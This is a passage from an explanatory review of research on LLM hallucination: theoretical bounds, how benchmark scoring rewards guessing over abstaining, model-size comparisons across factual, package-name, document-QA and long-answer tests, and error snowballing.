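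Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that limited memory can cause false statements even if a model has seen every fact in training. They assume the model gives each plausible claim a confidence score, and ask which errors it should make when it can't store everything. Under the usual training objective, the best strategy is to recognize all the facts and give some false claims the same high confidence, rather than to forget some facts.

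Their theorem requires at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of memory per fact for a judge that accepts every true claim and a share $\varepsilon$ of the false ones. With 10 bits per fact, the judge accepts at least about 0.1% of false claims, and with 5 bits at least about 3%. Guo and Li found the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on book identification numbers. The memory in the theorem is only what the model devotes to these facts, not its whole capacity, but a smaller model presumably has less to devote.

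### Testing and extending the bounds

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. The hallucination rate can be lower than the singleton rate because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased.

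Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two sizes each of GPT-2 and Google's T5 on invented biographies. Fewer singletons again led to less hallucination. The size of the effect varied considerably with model type and capacity, so they drew conclusions only about its direction. All four models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the results don't show how the relationship changes in much larger models.

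The researchers also made the models less calibrated on purpose by repeating some training examples. In the smallest model, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40% when the singleton rate was about 28%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while it kept improving slowly in a model trained without repetition. In the GPT-2 models, repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. Miscalibration can therefore reduce hallucination, as the bound allows, but not every kind does.

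Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination altogether by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model generates a statement that isn't in its training text. In Kalai and Vempala's setting the training text is all true, so a model that never innovates never hallucinates. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that does innovate almost certainly hallucinates too, whether or not it is calibrated. If there are at most $K$ facts, and $|U|$ plausible statements are missing from the training text, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$

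$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\alpha\,|U|}\right)$$

With a million facts, 10 billion unseen statements and $\alpha$ = 1%, at least 99% of a model's new statements are false. Like the original theorem, this result assumes the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true, so it doesn't apply to new statements that a model can work out, such as sums.

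Das and Srivastava's new bound also doesn't weaken with more training data. Kalai and Vempala have a version that assumes only that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but its error term grows with the amount of training text. With the same numbers, it proves nothing once a model has trained on more than about 10,000 statements, which leaves open the possibility that enough data could eliminate hallucination. Their main bound avoids this problem by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency, which Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't require.

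However, the result is much weaker in terms of missing mass, because the missing mass is divided by $K+1$. With a missing mass of 20% and a million facts, it would guarantee a hallucination rate of only 0.00002%.

Das and Srivastava's experiment provides little evidence about modern models. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, and had people and language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The models that produced more new text also produced more text that failed this test. But the judges assessed whether the text was a plausible review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava also say it is unclear whether the relationship holds in modern language models.

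### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model can avoid false statements by abstaining, so OpenAI's paper argues that hallucination is inevitable only in base models. Its example is a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it doesn't imitate real text, but its confidence in the answers it gives can still match its accuracy. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model with both reliable confidence figures and few false statements.

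Base models rarely abstain, probably because people rarely write about facts they don't know. Post-training could teach models to abstain more often, but the paper argues that standard tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that could be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of the ten popular tests the paper reviews, nine give no credit for abstaining and one gives partial credit.

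The paper proposes that test instructions state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model with a probability $q$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure should abstain, because answering would lose it one point on average, while a model that is 95% sure would gain half a point by answering.

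The current incentive to guess may be stronger for small models, although this point isn't in the paper. On a test with four options per question, a model that can answer 20% of the questions without guessing gains 20 percentage points on average by guessing the rest, while one that can answer 60% gains only 10.

The arithmetic shows that standard scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't show that scoring is the main reason models guess. Developers can train models to abstain even though most tests penalize it. On SimpleQA, for example, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains far more often than o4-mini and is almost as accurate.

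OpenAI argues that abstaining can be easier for a small model, giving the example of a model that knows no Māori. It also points out that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, but calibration alone may not help a model decide when to abstain. A weather forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days will be wet.

The Māori example works because the small model has no knowledge of Māori at all. Small models more often have patchy knowledge, such as the birthdays of some people but not others. To abstain on the right questions, a model has to distinguish the facts it has stored from those it hasn't, and Guo and Li's result suggests that this takes memory too. If the model assigns some false claims the same confidence as facts, no confidence threshold can separate them. Guo and Li conclude that eliminating false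 answers about arbitrary facts takes a lot of memory unless the model also rejects more true answers. A small model can make as few false statements as a large one, but it will probably have to decline more questions that it could have answered correctly.

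## Wrong answers and admitted ignorance on factual questions

A model gives a false answer to a factual question only when it lacks the fact and answers anyway. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models to describe people, businesses, paintings and other subjects. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each gave a description that fitted the subject 38.8% of the time. For the other subjects, Llama declined to answer about half the time and Gemma almost never did. As a result, 30% of Llama's responses described the subject wrongly, compared with 59% of Gemma's.

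Both models have a $k$ of about 0.39 in the formula $h \approx (1-k)\,g$, but Llama's guess rate $g$ is 0.49 and Gemma's is 0.96. The models are nearly the same size, so the difference in guessing probably comes from training.

Tests can't fully separate the two quantities. If a model declines a question it could have answered, the test counts the fact as missing, so a very cautious model looks less knowledgeable than it is.

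### What the hallucination rate divides by

Some tests divide the number of wrong answers by all questions, and others by the questions the model attempted. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, divides the number of wrong answers by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. If guesses nearly always fail, the result is close to how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

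The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a large model answers 68% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 70% of the rest, while a small model answers 20% correctly and guesses wrongly on 30% of the rest:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Large model | Small model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses that aren't correct | 70% | 30% |
| All questions | 0.70 × 32% = 22.4% | 0.30 × 80% = 24% |
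| Attempted questions | 22.4 / 90.4 = 24.8% | 24 / 44 = 54.5% |

By the first measure, the small model hallucinates less than half as often as the large one. The two models answer almost the same share of all questions wrongly, but when the small model does answer, it is wrong more than twice as often as the large one.

A hallucination rate can be the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions, of the questions the model attempted, or of the questions it didn't get right. The first shows how many false answers a user will get, the second how far to trust an answer the model gives, and the third whether the model abstains when it should. A "70% hallucination rate" is easy to misread as meaning that 70% of the answers are false. The three figures can be far apart even for a single model. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% of all questions wrongly, which was 54%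 of those it attempted and 33% of those it didn't get right.

Guess rates are also hard to compare between a large and a small model because the large model misses mainly the most obscure questions, while the small model also misses many easier ones. A large model may have partial knowledge about more of the questions it misses, which could make it more likely to guess. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models miss.

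### How AA-Omniscience works

The original version of the test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (the answer is 24.8).

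A program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous. The researchers also tested models from many developers on the questions to make sure the questions were hard enough. They acknowledge that using GPT-5 could favor OpenAI's models if its wording suits those models better.

The models answer without documents or web search, and are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The test therefore measures how often a model guesses despite a warning not to. Models may guess more often when users give no such warning.

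Another model then grades the responses. For the coal question, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the decimal place, while "28.0" is incorrect. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, the three measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

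The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

Only three of the 36 models in the original study scored above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth, but every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

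The published accuracies and hallucination rates allow a comparison of all the denominators:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, of responses not correct | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |
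| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |

The last three columns are calculated from rounded figures. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, gives the fewest false answers, at 22% of all questions. GPT-5 gets more than twice as many questions right, but it also gives more than twice as many false answers. When Haiku does answer, it is wrong about as often as GPT-5, so its low rate comes from answering fewer questions.

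### The change to version 1.1

In October 2026 the company replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. It also switched to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to grade the answers. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because the questions are harder, so comparing one model's score on it with another's on the original would be misleading.

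The company has again published some of the questions, so developers could train their models on them. So far there is little sign that they have. Across the 86 models at launch, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference implies that it answers about 22% of all questions wrongly, which is about 69% of those it doesn't get right. It closely resembles the large model in the earlier example.

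Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answers about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% falsely. It therefore gets about 9 percentage points fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1, but gives only about a fifth as many false answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

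Artificial Analysis now bases 10% of its overall Intelligence Index on accuracy in this test and 5% on avoiding hallucinations. A developer that wants a high ranking therefore has some reason to train its models to abstain, although accuracy counts for twice as much.

### Accuracy and guessing by size

The original study compared accuracy and net scores with parameter counts among open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose sizes are public. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Parameter count alone also didn't predict a model's net score.

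In Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the very large Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate than smaller open models. But Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less. Its hallucination rate of 51% was one of the lowest in the test. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also had a better net score than other models of similar or larger size. The smaller version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, however, did poorly on both knowledge and reliability, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

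The net score needs care when comparing sizes, because it is much harder for a less accurate model to score above zero. Ignoring partial answers, a model with accuracy $k$ and guess rate $g$ has a positive net score only if

$$g < \frac{k}{1-k}$$

| Accuracy | Guess rate needed for a positive net score |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | Below 11% |
| 20% | Below 25% |
| 40% | Below 67% |
| Above 50% | Any |

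If a model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, a small model that gets 10% of the questions right must abstain on almost nine tenths of the rest to reach zero. A large model that gets 60% right will have a positive score even if it never abstains. If both models guess wrong on half of the questions they can't answer and abstain on the other half, their net scores are −35 and 40. A low score for a small model therefore doesn't show that it was trained to guess more. But a small model can also outscore a larger one by abstaining more often, without storing more facts.

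General ability doesn't guarantee a good result either. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, did well on the company's broader index of model ability but had poor net scores because they guessed too often.

### Recognizing a subject and knowing its details

AA-Omniscience counts an answer as wrong whether the model misses a small detail or fails to recognize the subject at all. *KGHaluBench* separates these cases. It draws subjects at random from Wikidata and has the model describe each one in about 200 words, including three particular facts. In one question, these facts are Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children.

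Software first checks whether the model abstained. If the model answered, the software compares the response with the subject's Wikipedia description, mostly by meaning and partly by shared words. A response that is too different counts as a failure to recognize the subject. If the response passes, other models check whether it states each of the three facts correctly. The recognition check agreed with human judgments 79% of the time, and the fact check 88% of the time.

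Robertson and colleagues gave each model 150 questions in each of ten runs. They then compared five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with large commercial models, whose sizes are undisclosed:

| Measure | Models of 8 to 32 billion parameters | Large commercial models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed to recognize the subject, of attempted questions | 54.75% | 11.91% |
| Details wrong or missing, when the model recognized the subject | about 52% | about 27% |

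Recognition failures fall by more than three quarters, while errors of detail fall by only about half. Even among the stronger models, about 40% of the responses that reached the fact check had exactly one wrong or missing fact. Users may trust these responses more readily than a description of the wrong person, because they are mostly correct.

One would expect this if models mainly store the facts that appear most often in their training text. Many articles that mention an album also name the artist, but fewer name the record label. A larger model can recognize many more albums and still lack the label for a large share of them.

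However, two features of the test probably make large models look worse on details than they are. The fact check covers only subjects that a model has recognized, and large models recognize more obscure subjects, so they face harder questions about details. If small and large models had to give details for the same subjects, the improvement with size would probably be greater. The check also counts a missing fact as an error, even when a model correctly describes an actor and says that it doesn't know where he was born, which is admitted ignorance rather than hallucination.

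The test's overall accuracy score has a different problem, because it can reward a model for declining to answer even when this gives the user no information. A response earns one point for each correct fact, up to three, and an abstention earns one point. A model that declined every question would get 33%, before an adjustment for difficulty. All five small models score below this, between 20% and 29%.

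Some of the gap between the two groups may come from training rather than size, since two models of almost equal size also differed widely. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B correctly described about 68% of the subjects, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B correctly described about 44%, only slightly more than the much smaller Gemma-2-9B. Neither Llama nor Qwen abstained often, so caution doesn't explain the difference.

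### Small and large models from one developer

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training. Robertson and colleagues tested four such pairs, and their published rates are enough to estimate how often each model guessed:

| Model | Recognized the subject | Abstained | Described it wrongly | Guess rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 31% | 30% | 49% |
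| Llama-3.1-405B | 55% | 38% | 7% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22% | 56% | 22% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47% | 39% | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78% | 0.4% | 22% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 0.3% | 11% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46% | 50% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 42% |

The guess rate here is the number of wrong descriptions divided by the combined number of wrong descriptions and abstentions. It covers only recognition of the subject, not the three details. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 models, but the mini versions are presumably smaller.

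In all four pairs, the larger model recognized more subjects, but the guess rate did not vary consistently with size. It was almost the same within the gpt-oss pair, despite a sixfold difference in size, and within the GPT-4.1 pair. But the GPT-4.1 models guessed more than three times as often as the gpt-oss models. OpenAI developed all four of these models, so guess rates can differ widely even between series from the same developer.

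In the other two pairs, Llama-3.1-8B guesses about three times as often as Llama-3.1-405B, but GPT-5-mini guesses much less often than GPT-5. Small models may be worse at recognizing which facts they lack, as Guo and Li's theory suggests, and the Llama result is consistent with this. If so, the GPT-5 result suggests that training can outweigh the disadvantage. Neither pair settles the question, because Meta and OpenAI may have trained their smaller models differently from their larger ones.

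GPT-5-mini described only 4% of the subjects wrongly, compared with 7% for GPT-5, but it declined half of the questions. GPT-4.1-mini, which almost never declines, recognized 78% of the subjects. If GPT-5-mini has stored about as much information, it could have correctly described roughly another third of all the subjects, but the published figures don't show whether it has. Robertson and colleagues warn that models that abstain too often become less useful, and suggest that a model should at least tell users where they could find the answer.

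The comparison between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 also depends on the choice of denominator. The two models got almost the same share of their attempted descriptions wrong, 7.7% and 8.2% respectively. But GPT-5-mini looks about six times better by guess rate, while GPT-5 looks almost twice as good by the number of subjects recognized.

A much smaller test also showed no simple relationship between size and false answers. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for his own biography and checked the replies himself. He is a software researcher who isn't widely known, so a model's training data is unlikely to contain much about him.

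GPT-5, its smaller versions GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and GPT-4o-mini made no false statements, while GPT-4o made two. gpt-oss-20b made at least ten, including an invented date of birth, and xAI's flagship Grok 4 made nine. Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave no biography and replied that there was no widely recognized person of that name, which Monperrus accepts as true. The 32-billion-parameter version wrote a biography with seven errors.

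These counts are little more than anecdotes because they come from one person, one prompt and one reply from each model. They also don't account for reply length. The longest reply, from gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5-nano, so it had much more room for false statements.

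## Invented entities, supplied documents and long answers

Larger models can correctly answer more short factual questions, but they aren't consistently less likely to guess when they lack an answer. Users also ask for things that don't exist, information about documents they supply, and answers several paragraphs long. The benefit of size varies between these tasks, and sometimes between two requests of the same kind.

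### Requests for things that don't exist

DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 671 billion parameters, was asked how to use dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that does not exist. It replied with an install command, a list of options and a security tip. This kind of error can be dangerous because programmers install packages, which are ready-made code, from a public registry, and an attacker can register a name there that models tend to invent. Anyone who then follows the model's instructions installs the attacker's code.

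Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models this request and 269 other flawed ones. Some requests were theoretically impossible to fulfil, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in a stream of any length with a fixed amount of memory. Others included plausible names for packages, files or language features that didn't exist. A response counted as a hallucination if it supplied code that relied on something false, even with a warning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

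| Parameters | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible invented names | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion or fewer | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 similar requests that a model could fulfill, and the 17 models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses. The larger models therefore didn't do better simply by refusing more requests of every kind.

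Impossibility results appear in many textbooks and lecture notes, so a larger model is more likely to have learned them. But no text lists the packages that don't exist. To reject an invented name, a model has to detect that the name was missing from its training data, even though it resembles real ones. The models accepted invented JavaScript packages in 94% of cases but misspelled names in only 14%, probably because a model can match a misspelled name to a real package in its training data.

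A model probably has enough storage capacity to learn which packages exist. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, counted about 3.4 million packages in the main JavaScript registry. By Guo and Li's bound, a model needs roughly 10 bits per name, or 34 million bits in total, to accept all the real names and only 0.1% of invented ones. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 400 times as much. A more likely obstacle is that most packages appear too rarely in the training text for a model to learn their names.

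The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so comparing the size groups exaggerates the effect of size if newer models are also better trained. Dasu and colleagues therefore regard OpenAI's two gpt-oss models as the cleanest comparison, because they share a family and a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%, a difference of about five requests) but not on invented names (80% against 79%).

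However, the gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models, and they differ much more in total parameters (117 and 21 billion) than in active ones (5.1 and 3.6 billion). Extra storage alone may therefore not help much, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of extra computation per token. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models are dense and both date from 2024. The 7-billion-parameter version hallucinated on 69% of the requests and the 32-billion-parameter version on 37%, so size may matter more than the gpt-oss results suggest.

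The largest models also differ widely. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted every invented JavaScript and Rust package, while MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, accepted half of them. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest overall rate of the 17 models, at 23%, but on 28 of the 361 requests it used up its output limit on reasoning and gave no answer.

Models also invent packages when the request doesn't mention one. Krishna and colleagues mostly asked for ordinary code, such as a program to parse XML quickly, and checked whether every package in the response existed. They tested 11 models in JavaScript, Python and Rust. Larger models invented packages less often, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and the share of responses that contained an invented package. Size accounts for about 29% of the variation (the square of the correlation).

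Models based on Llama 3.1 show how much of the rest may come from training:

| Model | Parameters | Responses with an invented package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 22.8% |
| Dracarys, Abacus.AI's version of Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 12.8% |
| Nemotron, Nvidia's version of Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.8% |

Meta's 70-billion-parameter model had a higher hallucination rate than its 8-billion one, and Nvidia's further training, which produced Nemotron, apparently cut the rate by more than 90% without adding parameters. But the measure doesn't account for how many packages a model recommends, so Nemotron's rate may be low partly because it names fewer.

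### Questions about a supplied document

When a user supplies a document, the model has to find the relevant passage rather than recall the facts from training, and detect when no such passage exists. Model size seems to help more consistently with finding facts than with detecting that they are missing.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested both abilities in 35 open models. Software filled a database with invented facts and generated documents from it, so Roig knew the right answer to every question in advance. Some questions had answers in the documents. Others were traps that asked about something the documents never mentioned, so any specific answer was a fabrication. With 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, the results included:

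| Model | Correct when the answer was in one document | Fabricated answers to trap questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 39.98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.0% | 49.50% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 95.1% | 26.51% |
| Qwen3-4B, original version | 80.2% | 57.44% |
| Qwen3-4B, later version | 88.2% | 25.30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.8% | 20.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.9% | 21.03% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 91.1% | 3.37% |

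Each model's fabrication rate is its lowest across four temperature settings. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Users who don't know the best temperature for their model will probably see somewhat higher rates.

Among the Llama models, each increase in size improves the ability to find facts, but the 70-billion-parameter model fabricates more often than the 8-billion one. The 70-billion model finds facts about as well as GLM-4.5-Air, yet fabricates almost 15 times as often. Training can reduce fabrication without adding parameters. The later version of Qwen3-4B fabricates less than half as often as the original, and slightly less often than Llama-3.1-405B, which has a hundred times as many parameters.

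Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. The evidence supports this, but Roig understates the effect of size. Roig describes the rates of Llama-3.1-405B and Llama-3.1-8B as similar, although the larger model's rate is a third lower. Qwen3 models also improve with size up to 14 billion parameters, then level off. Only seven of the 35 models fabricated on fewer than 10% of the trap questions, and the smallest of them, Qwen3-Next, has 80 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion per token. The best model under 10 billion parameters, the later Qwen3-4B, fabricated on 25%. Small models can therefore beat much larger ones that handle missing information badly, but none in this test came close to the best large models.

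With 128,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-405B lost almost all of its advantage on trap questions, as its rate rose to 31% and Llama-3.1-8B's fell to 32%. The small model's accuracy over all the questions fell from 54% to 44%, so it hadn't become more reliable. At the lowest temperature, 14% of its responses also ran on to the length limit.

Large models can fail badly on long documents too, even if they do well on short ones. GLM-4.6 fabricated on 7% of trap questions at 32,000 tokens and on 70% at 200,000, while the later Qwen3-4B stayed near 26%. All of these results come from one test with English documents generated from templates, and Roig notes that nobody has confirmed them with a different method.

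### How errors build up in long answers

A model continues from its own earlier text, so one error can lead to others, an effect researchers call snowballing. If it gets someone's university wrong in the second sentence of a biography, it may then name professors and classmates from the wrong university.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, claims that errors snowball faster in larger models even though these models have more factual knowledge. The paper covers 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote biographies, answers to open-ended factual questions, and descriptions of subjects that people had asked chatbots about. Claude checked each claim against web searches for the first two tasks and against collected web pages for the third.

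To explain the effect, Chakrabarti compares each model with an "oracle", usually a larger model from the same family. If the model gives a possible next token $x$ the probability $p_M(x)$ and the oracle gives it $p_O(x)$, their disagreement is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

The average squared disagreement, over the tokens that the model might pick, splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\delta]\bigr)^2 + \text{Var}[\delta]$$

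The first part, which Chakrabarti calls bias, is the square of the average disagreement. The second, risk, measures how much the disagreement varies from token to token.

For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 50% each to 1950 and 1951 as a birth year, while the oracle assigns them 90% and 10%. Then $\delta$ is −0.59 for 1950 and 1.61 for 1951. The average is 0.51, so the bias is 0.26, the risk is 1.21 and the total is 1.47. Most of the total is risk, because 1950 is a fine choice but 1951 makes the model continue from a date that is unlikely under the oracle.

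The model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal this continuing disagreement. In the Qwen3 models, uncertainty about the next token jumps at the first false claim and loses half of that increase within one token, while the disagreement with the oracle takes about three to five tokens to fall by half. Chakrabarti argues that the model therefore continues confidently from its mistake.

Risk and bias both shrink in absolute terms as the Qwen3 models grow. Risk's share of the squared disagreement with the oracle rises from 31% in Qwen3-1.7B to 49% in Qwen3-14B only because bias shrinks faster, though Chakrabarti presents the rise as a sign that risk gets worse with size. Disagreeing with the oracle also isn't the same as being wrong, because the oracle is another language model that makes false claims itself.

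### Do larger models degrade faster?

The paper's main measure of degradation is the rise in the rate of false claims from the start of an answer to the end, divided by the rate at the start. The results look quite different without this division. For the open-ended questions, the published figures give:

| Model | False claims at the start | False claims at the end | Rise in points | Rise relative to the start | Growth in the odds of a false claim |
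| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 8.8 | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 18.6 | 49% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 22.9 | 87% | 2.7 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20.5 | 97% | 2.7 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15.4 | 82% | 2.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17.0 | 153% | 3.1 times |

On these questions, each larger model makes fewer false claims than the next smaller one, both at the start of an answer and at the end. The rate of false claims rises over the course of an answer, and the rise in percentage points is largest for the model with 4 billion parameters. The odds of a false claim grow faster over an answer as model size increases up to 4 billion parameters, with no steady trend above that size. The largest model looks clearly worst only when the rise is measured relative to its rate at the start of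 the answer.

The relative measure is unfair to larger models because a rate that starts high has little room to rise. The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, comes from the biographies, where the share of false claims rises by a relative 5.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and 229.6% for Qwen3-32B. But 90.1% of the smaller model's claims are false at the start, so its relative rise could not exceed 11%.

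The claim has more support on the subjects from chatbot conversations. The share of false claims rises from 66% at the start of the answer to about 88% at the end for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 45% to about 85% for Qwen3-32B. The larger model degrades more by any of these measures and loses most of its advantage by the end. However, the trend across sizes is uneven, since Qwen3-14B's share rises by only 17 points, and the sample contains just 48 subjects. Large models may well degrade more on unfamiliar subjects, but this evidence is too limited to establish a general rule.

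A rising error rate doesn't prove that errors cause further errors, either. A biography may begin with the best-known facts and move on to obscure ones, which a model would get wrong more often even if its earlier claims were all true. To look for snowballing more directly, Chakrabarti compared claims that followed a true claim with claims that followed a false one. Using only answers that contained both kinds of claim removes some of the difference in difficulty between topics:

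| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Difference in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 | 1.71 |

In models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, a claim is about 20 percentage points more likely to be false after a false claim than after a true one. The ratio between these two error rates keeps rising with model size because larger models make fewer errors after a true claim. Some of the 20-point difference may not be snowballing, since neighboring claims may be about the same obscure part of a topic.

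The best evidence that token choices cause later errors is an experiment in which Chakrabarti altered those choices. Where the oracle gave a high probability to a token that the model underrated, software adjusted the model's probabilities to reduce the risk without changing the average disagreement. False claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in six models. These figures are optimistic because they use the best of several settings for each model. The method also needs a larger model to run alongside the one being adjusted. The results don't show that larger models are more prone to the problem, since the biggest reduction was in Llama-3.2-3B.

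A study of long answers in 30 languages points the other way on size. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, asked 11 open models about 51,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles. They trained another model to mark the false parts of each answer, and corrected its count for its own mistakes:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{P \cdot H}{R \cdot N}$$

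Here $H$ is the number of tokens the detector marks as false, $N$ is the total number of tokens, $P$ is the share of marked tokens that are false, and $R$ is the share of false tokens that it marks. If the detector marks 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a $P$ of 60% and an $R$ of 75%, the estimated rate is 8%.

The models' average hallucination rates across languages were between 7% and 12%. Overall, models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated significantly more than those with 7 to 9 billion. This was true of the Llama and Qwen models, but the larger Gemma model hallucinated more than the smaller one, and the two EuroLLM models didn't differ significantly. The estimates depend on an imperfect detector, which the researchers checked against human labels in only five of the languages.

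Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that the larger models' advantage grew with the length of the answer. If larger models lost accuracy faster in absolute terms, that advantage should have shrunk. This evidence is indirect because it compares longer answers with shorter ones, not the start and end of the same answer. The largest models tested had 9 billion parameters, so a model the size of Qwen3-32B might still degrade faster.

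## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

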